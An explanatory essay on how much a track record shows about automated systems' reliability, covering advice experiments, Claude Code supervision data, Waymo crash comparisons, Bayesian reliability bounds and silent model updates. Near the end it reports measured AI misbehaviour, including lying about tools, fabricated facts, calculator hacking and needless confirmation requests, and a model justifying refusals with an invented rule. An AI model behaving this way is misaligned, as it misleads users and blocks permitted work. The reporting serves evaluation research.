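The experiment shows little about how people learn about one particular system, because the researchers replaced the pool after every decision. They did this partly to stop participants from finding a good system early and staying with it. If participants could have kept a system, they could have learned much faster. When six systems in ten are poor, a randomly chosen system has a 40% chance of being good. That chance rises to 80% after one correct answer and 96% after two. Real systems seldom differ as much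 as these did, so real users would need more evidence. The share of poor systems in a pool is harder to learn. Someone who delegated 15 decisions at random would expect about ten correct answers with three poor systems in ten and about seven with six, and luck could easily hide that difference.

### Feedback and explanations

Biermann and his co-authors kept the algorithm the same and varied what participants knew about it. For each of 16 pictures, participants had 60 seconds to estimate the number of dots, which were far too many to count. They then saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas near the edge of the picture and scaled up the result. Because the dots were denser in the middle, its estimate was always too low.

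In their 2022 paper covering 1,263 participants, Biermann and colleagues report that people who received neither the true number nor an explanation of the algorithm moved, on average, towards its estimate in every round. Even people whose first guess lay between the algorithm's estimate and the true number tended to move away from the true number. The researchers concluded that people treated the advice as a credence good, meaning one whose quality people cannot judge even after using it.

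However, following the advice was often sensible. In the first round there were roughly 1,600 dots, the algorithm estimated about 600, and a typical first guess was about 400. *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025), a revised and extended version of the paper, reports that for people without feedback or an explanation, the biased advice was better on average than their own guesses in 14 of the 16 rounds. The revised paper also puts less emphasis on the credence-good interpretation, because that interpretation depends heavily on the task.

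The comparison between groups is more informative. Some participants saw which areas the algorithm had sampled, and could in principle have worked out that it would miss the dense middle. They followed its advice less, but their estimates didn't improve and may have become worse. Apparently they recognised that the algorithm was biased but didn't know how to correct for it. Others saw the true number after each round. They also followed the advice less, and their estimates improved. Participants who saw both did no better than those who saw neither.

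Feedback may have helped participants without teaching them much about the algorithm. They seem to have started from the last true number and judged whether the next picture had more dots or fewer. An employee who sees corrected invoices might likewise get better at bookkeeping while learning little about how often the agent fails. To distinguish the two kinds of learning, a researcher would have to measure both the quality of the finished accounts and the employee's estimate of the agent's failure rate.

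A further group of 302 people saw evenly spread dots in every second picture, which made the algorithm accurate on those pictures. These participants had both the explanation and the feedback. They followed the advice more closely when it was good, and Biermann and colleagues found no sign that the algorithm's successes on the even pictures made people trust it more on the uneven ones. This is encouraging for the bookkeeping firm because it suggests that people can learn separately how reliable a system is on invoices and on contracts. But the participants could see which kind of picture they had, while a user may not be able to tell an easy contract from a hard one.

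### What users of a coding agent do

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. By default it asks for permission before each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. Anthropic studied how this changed with experience among people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

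Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs attention. This is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean that the user has caught a mistake. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, and Claude attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% to users having already received enough help.

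Users may have learned that the agent was reliable enough to need less approval. Anthropic's data on its own staff fit this explanation. Between August and December, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, the models and the product also changed during those months, and Claude judged whether each task had succeeded.

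Users may also have changed a setting and become used to it. Anthropic acknowledges that the default pushes new users towards manual approval, and that some of them may just be adjusting the product to their preferences. The change of setting could also produce the rise in interruptions, even if nobody became more vigilant in either mode. If people interrupted 1% of turns when approving by hand and 21% when approving automatically, an increase in automatic approval from 20% to 40% would raise the overall rate from 5% to 9%.

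The third possibility is that the mix of users changed because some left, as the dissatisfied users did in the earlier examples. If 200 of 1,000 new users always approve automatically and the rest never do, the share who approve automatically rises from 20% to 40% once 500 of the cautious users leave. The dates make some selection very likely. Anthropic published the study 152 days after the first of these users could have signed up, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such people probably differed from the typical new user from the start. By their later sessions, they may also have been using a newer model.

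To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to follow the same accounts over time, including those that became inactive. They would also need to know which version of the system each session used and which results were wrong.

| Explanation | What the histories of individual users would show |
|---|---|
| Learning about the agent | More automatic approval on tasks the agent does well, and a return to manual approval after failures |
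| Settings and habits | A lasting switch to automatic approval, with little response to later failures |
| Different people remaining | A steady rate for each user, with the cautious ones leaving sooner |

Anthropic could test the effect of settings directly by giving a random half of new accounts a different default. It could use the hidden-score test, with scores for different kinds of coding task, to find out whether users were learning about reliability. Anthropic also mentions that interruptions may increase because experienced users attempt harder tasks, and more than one of these explanations could be true.

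Even clear evidence that users learn from experience would not establish how reliable the agent is. The rate of automatic approval measures how much risk users are willing to take. They may misjudge that risk, or may be working on projects where mistakes do little harm. It would be circular for a firm to trust an agent because many others do, if those others had also stopped checking its work.

Anthropic nonetheless argues that people give its agents less autonomy than the agents could handle. It compares the longest turns in Claude Code, about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, with an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's measures how long a person would need and the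 Claude Code figure measures how long the agent ran. A 50% success rate is also much too low for many unattended tasks, so users who give the agent less autonomy may be judging it correctly.

### Approval fatigue and the skill of checking

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention to them. Users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission.

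A 93% approval rate alone can't show whether users are paying attention. If one request in 100 is harmful, an attentive user might reject all the harmful ones and another 6% of requests for other reasons. An inattentive user might reject 7% of requests at random and let through 93% of the harmful ones. Both would approve 93% of requests. This matters for the track record because the firm would log both users' approvals as evidence that a person had checked the agent's actions.

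People may also supervise less closely where mistakes are harder to find. Anthropic estimates that when customers build their own agents on Claude, a person is involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The difference may arise partly because approving every step is less practical when a task has many steps, and partly because complex tasks come disproportionately from experienced users, as Anthropic suspects.

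A person who delegates a task for a long time may also lose some of the skill to check it. An employee who no longer matches invoices by hand could become slower to notice an outdated tax rate, and a new employee might never learn to notice it. Anthropic's usage data don't measure this, and users who approve more actions automatically have not necessarily become worse programmers. But if the skill does fade, the agent's record will improve because people catch fewer of its errors.

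Suppose the firm's agent does 10,000 tasks a year and its failure rate stays at 2%. The employee gradually checks a smaller, randomly chosen share of the results and becomes less likely to spot an error when checking.

| Year | Results checked | Errors caught when checking | Failures recorded | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 180 | 20 |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 80 | 120 |
| 3 | 20% | 60% | 24 | 176 |

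The number of recorded failures falls by 87%, which may lead the firm to check even less. Dividing recorded failures by the number of results checked removes the effect of checking less often, but the rate still falls from 1.8% to 1.2% because the employee catches fewer of the errors in those results. The firm can measure this decline in error detection by planting known errors each year. It could also have the employee process a random sample of invoices without seeing the agent's answers, then compare the two sets of answers. This would take up some of the time the agent saves, but it would give the employee regular practice.

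## What the driverless-car record shows

Driverless taxis are a good test of what a long track record can establish, because people rarely overlook a serious car crash, whereas a wrong invoice can go unnoticed for years. US regulators have also required companies to report their crashes since 2021, and human drivers provide a failure rate for comparison. Nearly all the usable evidence concerns Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, explains in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that companies don't have to report their mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it.

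### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they were safe. Their inputs, as summarised in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, were the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and a confidence level of 95%. The 3/n rule, with miles in place of tasks, then gives the distance the cars would have to cover without a death:

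n = about 2.996 / 0.0000000109 = about 275 million miles

A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to cover the required distance of about 275 million miles. If one person died during that driving, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles, and if two people died, to about 578 million.

It takes much longer to show that a fleet is somewhat safer than human drivers. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites an estimate from RAND, the research organisation where Kalra and Paddock worked, that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. A rough calculation gives the same figure. Over that distance, there would be about 54.5 deaths at the human rate and 43.6 at a rate 20% lower. The difference of 10.9 is about 1.65 times the standard deviation of the lower count, which is just enough for 95% confidence.

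Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before a public launch. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher objects that their calculation, unlike conservative Bayesian inference, leaves out the confidence that developers' precautions justify before a car reaches the road.

### Waymo's crash comparisons

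Waymo's safety data cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. That was still the latest total in late November. The fleet adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so the total probably passed 275 million in July.

| Crashes involving a Waymo vehicle | Observed | Expected at human rates | Reduction | 95% interval |
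|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are approximate and are calculated from the rates and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals use the Poisson distribution, which is standard for counts of rare events, and do not include any uncertainty in the human rates.

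Human drivers in the US cover about three trillion miles a year, and Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) suggests that Waymo's much smaller total limits the comparison. Waymo replies that the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller group, which is its own. With 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million Waymo miles, the uncertainty interval hardly changes once the human group exceeds 100 million miles. Waymo is right about chance variation, but more miles wouldn't correct a bad comparison.

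Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of the analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), in a peer-reviewed journal. It covers 56.7 million miles and reports significantly lower rates for all three outcomes. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. None of the 11 crash types showed a statistically significant increase.

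The reduction is smaller for rear-end crashes. In the data through June 2026, Waymo cars were in 88 rear-end crashes that caused injuries, compared with 169 expected. Those 88 make up almost half of all their injury crashes. The totals include crashes regardless of fault, and a driverless car has limited control over the driver behind it.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in San Francisco, Waymo's cars had a lower crash rate than human Uber drivers, while those of its competitor Cruise had a higher one. The samples were too small for a firm conclusion. Cruise's programme later shut down after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Judging driverless cars in general by Waymo's record therefore introduces survivorship bias, because it leaves out programmes that shut down.

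### Deaths

Waymo has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone, so it groups deaths with serious injuries. A death and an incapacitating injury therefore count the same.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS summary, found no fatal crashes in the federal reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. There has been at least one since. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Waymo may not be to blame, but a fair comparison with human drivers has to count this crash, because the human death rate also includes crashes that the other party caused.

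At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's distance. If the motorcyclist's death was the only one, Waymo's observed rate is about a third of the human rate, but the 95% upper bound is 4.74 divided by 271.3 million, or about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is well above the human rate. Even with no deaths, the bound would have been 1.10, still slightly above the human rate. Waymo's mileage is enough to show a large reduction in injury crashes, but not yet enough by itself to show that the cars kill fewer people.

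The result for serious injuries gives some reason to expect fewer deaths. If deaths make up the same share of severe crashes for Waymo as for human drivers, they should also fall by about 95%. But Waymo's three severe crashes are too few to check whether the share is the same. Suppose five of the 58 severe crashes expected of human drivers would have been fatal, and all three of Waymo's were. Fatal crashes would then be down only 40%, even though severe crashes were down 95%.

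Waymo also points out that its cars don't speed, drink or get distracted, which are leading causes of fatal crashes. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that people cause, but weaker evidence about any new kind of fatal mistake that only software would make.

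The counting rules could also leave out some deaths. Waymo counts a crash as severe only if a police report records an incapacitating injury or a death, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. It also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car. Police databases leave out untouched vehicles too, so the same rule applies to human drivers, but the comparison would not show whether driverless cars make other drivers swerve into each other more often than human-driven cars do.

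### How the human benchmark is built

The expected numbers in the table depend on a benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same miles. Waymo's researchers start with police-recorded crashes in the counties where its cars operate and divide by the miles people drove there. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways.

A driverless fleet's record shows how often its own vehicles crashed, so it should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles among human drivers rather than the rate of crashes. In 2022, vehicles in the US travelled 3.2 trillion miles, and police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

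The same choice affects the distance needed to show safety. According to the website Driverless Future, Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, which would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to 291 million. If fatal crashes involved 1.5 vehicles on average, counting vehicles would lower the requirement to about 194 million.

Next, the researchers correct for unreported crashes. A federal study estimated that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so the researchers divide the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without the correction, the injury benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmarks for airbags and serious injuries aren't corrected this way, so they probably understate Waymo's advantage.

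Finally, the researchers calculate the human crash rate by giving more weight to the parts of each county where Waymo drives most. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two elsewhere, and do 20% of their driving downtown, so their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 4.8. If the fleet had 2.4 crashes per million miles, its rate would be only 14% lower than the human average, but half that of people driving the same mix of streets.

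Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes also depends on how much of its driving is in each city. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles. If the company moved cars from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the overall figure could improve even if its cars drove no better in either city.

### Adjusting for time and place

*Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) reproduces Waymo's account of two peer-reviewed studies by its researchers. The first compared human drivers across the 50 most populous US urban areas. On surface streets, which exclude freeways, drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. A national average was off by a factor of about three for both cities, too high for Boston and too low for Memphis. Across all 50 areas, the fatal-crash rate was 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways.

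These differences are large enough to change Kalra and Paddock's answer substantially. If 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles were the average, a fleet would have to drive over 800 million miles without a death in a city with a third of that rate, but only about 90 million in a city with three times the rate. A fleet could meet the standard much sooner in Memphis than in Boston.

The second study added the hour and the day of the week to the comparison in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Between midnight and 4am, human crash rates were two to five times the average on weekdays and 2.5 to six times on weekends. Only about 1.5% of human driving takes place in those hours, but Waymo's share is about four times as large. If overnight driving were four times as dangerous as other driving, Waymo's mix of hours alone would raise the expected number of crashes by about 13%, so a comparison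 that ignored the hour would be unfair to Waymo.

The study found that driverless cars had 359 fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles than human drivers would have had at the same places and times. More than half of the difference, 189 crashes, came between 8pm and 4am.

The human benchmark includes night-time drivers who are drunk or exhausted. The comparison is therefore useful to a city that wants to know what happens when Waymo replaces a typical mile of driving. A passenger who would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober driver may gain less. Waymo says a benchmark of unimpaired drivers would be useful, but that nobody has good figures on how many miles people drive sober or drunk. It also says it knows of no suitable public data on taxis.

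### Differences that remain after matching

None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow. Because Waymo's cars are compared with local drivers, the comparison includes little driving in snow by either group, so it can't show how the cars would perform in a Canadian winter. Waymo plans to reach Toronto in 2028, according to El Español.

Waymo also chooses where to operate. In May 2026 it paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites. This was a sensible precaution, but it kept a difficult task out of the record, as happens when an employee withholds hard contracts from an agent. The surface-street comparison doesn't cover freeways in any case.

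Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo drove nearly half of its recent miles in California without a passenger. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that deploy an airbag have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. Empty cars therefore can't explain most of the reduction in injury crashes.

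Critics cited by Infobae argue that a comparison with older cars and distracted drivers mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, addresses part of this objection. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer vehicles seem to account for only a small part of the difference. Also, emergency braking mostly prevents a car from hitting the one in front, whereas Waymo's largest reductions are at intersections.

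The 271.3 million miles also combine several releases of software and hardware. Waymo says that splitting them would leave too little data, and that recent driving makes up most of the total. The lack of data is a real constraint. Human drivers would have about 2.1 serious-injury crashes in ten million miles, so a release no safer than human drivers would still have a 12% chance of driving that far without one.

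Subtracting one update from the next shows how the cars have driven recently. In June, Waymo (2026) reported 47 fewer severe crashes through March, a 94% reduction, which implies three crashes against 50 expected. In the update three months later, the figures were three crashes against 58 expected. The latest quarter therefore seems to have added no severe crashes, where human drivers would have had eight. This is encouraging, although some police reports may not have arrived in time to be counted.

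### Independent checks and criticisms

Waymo's staff produced most of the results above, and Quartz reports calls for more independent evaluations. Teoh and his co-authors provide one in a preprint submitted to a journal. The main difficulty is that, until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, including incidents that human drivers would never call the police about, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway.

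The researchers removed duplicates from 1,692 federal records, leaving 977 incidents, and excluded those that were not real crashes, not on public roads or not under automated control. They then read the description of each remaining incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They settled disagreements by discussion.

This left Waymo with 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Collision Repair Mag reports that human drivers had 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion miles, or about 4.1 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The researchers' judgements about which crashes to count are subjective, but even if they had wrongly rejected as many Waymo crashes as they accepted, its rate would still have been more than a third lower. They found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, close to Waymo's own result.

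Results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent police reporting. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, so that rate probably reflects two or three crashes.

The IIHS analysis is independent, but it relies on Waymo's mileage data and crash reports that companies submit. It doesn't adjust for time of day or the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. IIHS president David Harkey says the results show that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

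According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can work as public relations, playing down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Waymo has published its data so that others can reproduce its crash figures, which resolves some doubts about their accuracy. But crash figures can still miss the kinds of problems Koopman describes, because a car can block a fire engine without crashing. Waymo itself says that lower crash rates don't establish that a car is "safe enough", and it uses a separate review to make that judgement before each release.

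### When the log omits the type of failure

The safety monitor that Salako and Muhammad studied can fail by missing a real danger or by intervening needlessly. Needless interventions can be hard to identify because, if the car brakes and nothing happens, an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't braked.

The type of failure affects how much it reveals about a monitor. Suppose a good monitor intervenes needlessly once in a million decisions and misses a danger once in a billion, while a bad one makes each mistake once in 100,000 decisions. A single logged failure of unknown type lowers the odds that the monitor is good by a factor of about 20, but one known to be a missed danger lowers them by a factor of 10,000.

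Salako and Muhammad found that the missing detail doesn't affect their conservative bounds while there are no failures, but it can matter greatly after one. In one example, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who takes the type of failure into account then needs about ten trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who doesn't. Under weaker assumptions about how rare each type can be, no number of correct decisions is enough.

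An assessor who doesn't know the types can repeat the calculation for every possible combination and use the lowest confidence. These examples concern individual decisions by one component, and Salako and Muhammad don't convert them into crashes per mile. They also warn that their results apply only between significant software updates, whereas Waymo's published totals combine several releases.

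## Whether a record carries over to a new version or a new use

Waymo combines miles from several software releases because it would have too little data on each one alone. Firms that use AI models have less control over version changes, because most of them access a model over the internet and its developer can change it between tasks. Many firms also give the model longer and harder tasks as they come to trust it.

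A firm can often correct its record with simple arithmetic if only the mix of uses has changed. If the version has changed, the firm must either assume something about the change or test the new version on old work.

### Reweighting to a new mix of uses

Suppose the bookkeeping agent has done 1,000 tasks on one version, and an employee has checked every result. The agent failed on nine of 900 invoices (1%) and eight of 100 contract amendments (8%), or 1.7% of all tasks. Next year the firm wants amendments to make up 40% of the work. If the agent stays the same, the firm should expect a failure rate of

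0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 8% = 3.8%

This calculation gives each past amendment a weight of 4 and each past invoice a weight of two-thirds. The forecast therefore depends heavily on only 100 amendments, and its margin of error grows from about 0.8 percentage points to 2.2. The 1,000 past tasks give a forecast about as precise as 300 tasks drawn from the new mix would.

If the agent has never tried a kind of task, there are no past results to reweight. Suppose the firm also wants the agent to prepare tax returns, in a mix of 50% invoices, 30% amendments and 20% returns. Failures on invoices and amendments will come to about 2.9% of all tasks, and failures on returns could add anything from zero to 20 percentage points. Processing more invoices won't narrow that range. But if the agent does 30 trial returns without an error, the upper end of the overall failure rate falls from 22.9% to about 4.8%.

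A record on short tasks may not carry over to longer ones. If steps were independent and equally hard, an agent that fails at one step in 1,000 would fail on about 1% of ten-step tasks and 18% of 200-step tasks. A firm that has only tried ten-step tasks can't check either assumption. In a longer task, an early mistake might spoil everything after it, or the agent might notice the mistake and correct it.

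Reweighting also assumes that the failure rate on each kind of task stays the same. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) distinguishes covariate shift, where the inputs change, from concept shift, where the right answer for a given input changes. Reweighting can correct for covariate shift but not for concept shift. If the government changes a sales tax, for example, the agent may start to fail on invoices identical to ones it used to get right.

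The firm can reweight only by categories it recorded. Salako and Muhammad suggest that the log for a driverless car's safety monitor should include, where feasible, the software version and driving conditions for every decision. The equivalent for the bookkeeping agent would be the version, the kind of task and perhaps the supplier.

### Updates that users cannot see

A firm may not know which version it is using. *Silent updates* are undisclosed changes that noticeably affect a system's behaviour. The provider might retrain the model, edit its hidden instructions or adjust a safety filter without changing the product's name.

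*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers: seven companies that develop models and six that host them. It looked for a chain of custody, meaning a traceable link between the system that a developer tested for safety and the system that customers now use. A complete chain would require three things:

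- The developer names the exact version it evaluated.
- The API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests, identifies the version that responds.
- The documentation explains which changes lead to a new evaluation, or limit what the old one covers.

None of the 13 providers met the full criterion.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found similar gaps in a separate audit of nine developers and seven hosts. All nine developers offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently pointed to. Seven developers published quantitative safety results, but the results didn't identify the system being served well enough for an outsider to connect the two.

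The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" unchanged through ten documented releases in 19 months. A firm that had used it for a year would have seen about six releases on average. If the firm had completed 500 tasks without a failure, spread evenly over that year, only about 80 would belong to the latest release. Those 80 tasks would support an upper bound of about 3.7% on that release's failure rate, compared with 0.6% if all 500 counted.

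Anthropic came closest among the developers, because it named a fixed version that it had evaluated and that customers could request, but some of the results it reported were the highest scores across several internal versions. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each deployment by a hash, a code computed from its contents, so a tester who records the hash can later check whether the files are identical. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that better version records are technically feasible. Only one person scored the providers, though a co-author checked the evidence, and the scores cover what the companies disclose publicly, not what they record internally.

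The same model can also differ between hosts. Ferrara (2026) points out in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that companies usually compress models to run them more cheaply and seldom repeat the safety evaluation afterwards. Abraham and Bucknall found that only one of the seven hosts disclosed the numerical precision at which it served each model.

The ICML study also included four small probes of deployed systems. One examined responses that redirect a user towards safety without refusing, which a count of refusals would miss. Another compared DeepSeek V3 at different endpoints, the addresses where services offer the model. A third compared behaviour across languages within a single deployment, and the last repeated tests over 30 days with settings meant to remove random variation. Behaviour varied with the type of response, the serving context, the language and the date.

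These results are good evidence that a model's name doesn't determine its behaviour, but they don't show why the behaviour varied. A provider might have changed the model, its instructions or a filter during the 30 days. The difference between languages could exist without any update, since an unchanged system can be less reliable in Finnish than in English. A firm that started sending the agent Finnish invoices would be changing its mix of uses.

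*the name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of how hard it is to find out why a model behaves differently through different services. Through one service, a model justified about one refusal in ten by citing a numbered rule that wasn't in its logged instructions, but it never did this through another service. The caller couldn't tell whether the model had invented the rule or the service had added it.

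A test that finds no change is weak evidence that nothing has changed. If an update altered the responses to 1% of prompts, a test with 50 random prompts would have about a 60% chance of missing it. Repeating the same 50 prompts every day wouldn't improve the chance of catching it.

Some future systems may have no fixed version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes continual learning, in which a model keeps updating as it serves users. Each task could then slightly change the system whose reliability the firm is trying to estimate.

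### Using experience from before a change

Standard statistical methods discard the old record after any change to a system or its use. This is often wasteful, since a small repair seldom turns a good system into a terrible one. But the old record can't show how much difference the change made. According to *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007), only expert judgement can provide that estimate, and the experts' uncertainty often outweighs the information in the old data.

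Even a repair after a failure calls for some caution. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites work by Littlewood and Wright, who advise assessors to keep counting the failure, along with the earlier successes, and to assume that the repair made no difference. Suppose the firm wants to show that its agent fails on at most one task in 1,000, and the agent fails on task 300. If the firm restarts the count after the repair, the ordinary 95% bound requires about 3,000 more clean tasks. If it keeps the failure in the record, it needs about 4,400. (By this simple bound, restarting becomes the stricter choice if the failure comes after about 1,750 tasks.)

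*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to systems that have changed. Besides the usual inputs, the assessor must state a probability φ that the changed system is no worse than the old one.

The exact meaning of "no worse" matters a lot. In one example, which used an earlier form of the assumption, confidence in the new system rose until the old system had handled about 500 million demands without failure, then fell as the clean record grew longer. That form gave an overall probability that the new system was no worse than the old one, but did not require that probability to hold at every level of the old system's reliability. There is far more room for a new system to be worse when the old one was nearly perfect than when it was terrible. The least favourable prior therefore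 put the doubt about the change on the case where the old system was nearly perfect, and a very long clean record made that case more likely.

They solve this with a stronger assumption, which they call unconditional improvement. Under this assumption, the probability that the new system is at least as reliable as the old one is φ, however reliable the old one was. More clean operation before the change then always raises the guaranteed confidence, but only up to a limit. With an unlimited clean record before the change, the earlier formula for a single system gives the guaranteed confidence, with φ replacing the assessor's initial confidence θ.

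Before the new version has done any tasks, that confidence equals φ. So if the firm is 90% sure that an update did no harm, no record from before the update can make it more than 90% sure of the claim. The old record can still greatly reduce the number of clean tasks needed from the new version. In the earlier office example, a firm that was 10% confident in a new system needed about 5,700 clean tasks to be 95% sure that the system failed on at most one task in 1,000. With an unlimited clean record on the old version and φ at 90%, the firm would need only about 830 on the new one.

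Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car whose software stays the same while the season changes. In their example, difficult driving situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no riskier. They find that 1,000 clean winter scenarios are worth about 120 clean summer ones. They use the weaker form of the "no worse" assumption and stop at 1,000 winter scenarios, so their example doesn't rule out that confidence would eventually fall with a much longer winter record. They leave software updates to future work.

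Whether the stronger assumption is reasonable depends on the change. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and her co-authors give the example of adding an independent safety monitor that can only trigger a safe action. If the analysis is right, the new system can fail only where the old one would have failed. The bookkeeping firm could make a similar argument for a rule that holds every large payment for approval, if it cares about false payments and not late ones.

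This argument is much harder to make about a new or retrained model, which may fix some errors and introduce others. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, another ICML paper from 2026, proves that testing only a model's visible responses before an update can't reliably establish whether the model will stay aligned afterward. Alignment here includes being safe and honest.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

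Instead of assuming that the new model resembles the old one, a developer can give it the old model's work. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. They sample conversations from recent use of the old model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
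4. Another model grades each response for known kinds of misbehaviour, using fixed instructions. The share of responses with each kind is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers grade real responses from the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

The method was tested on models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The sample left out enterprise accounts, API requests and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for a firm whose agent reads invoices from attachments.

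For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour on 6 March 2026, before the release. They later made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. By then OpenAI had released the model, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. The published forecasts are the second set, so the researchers made them blind but not before release. Some of the results, per 100,000 responses, were:

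| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

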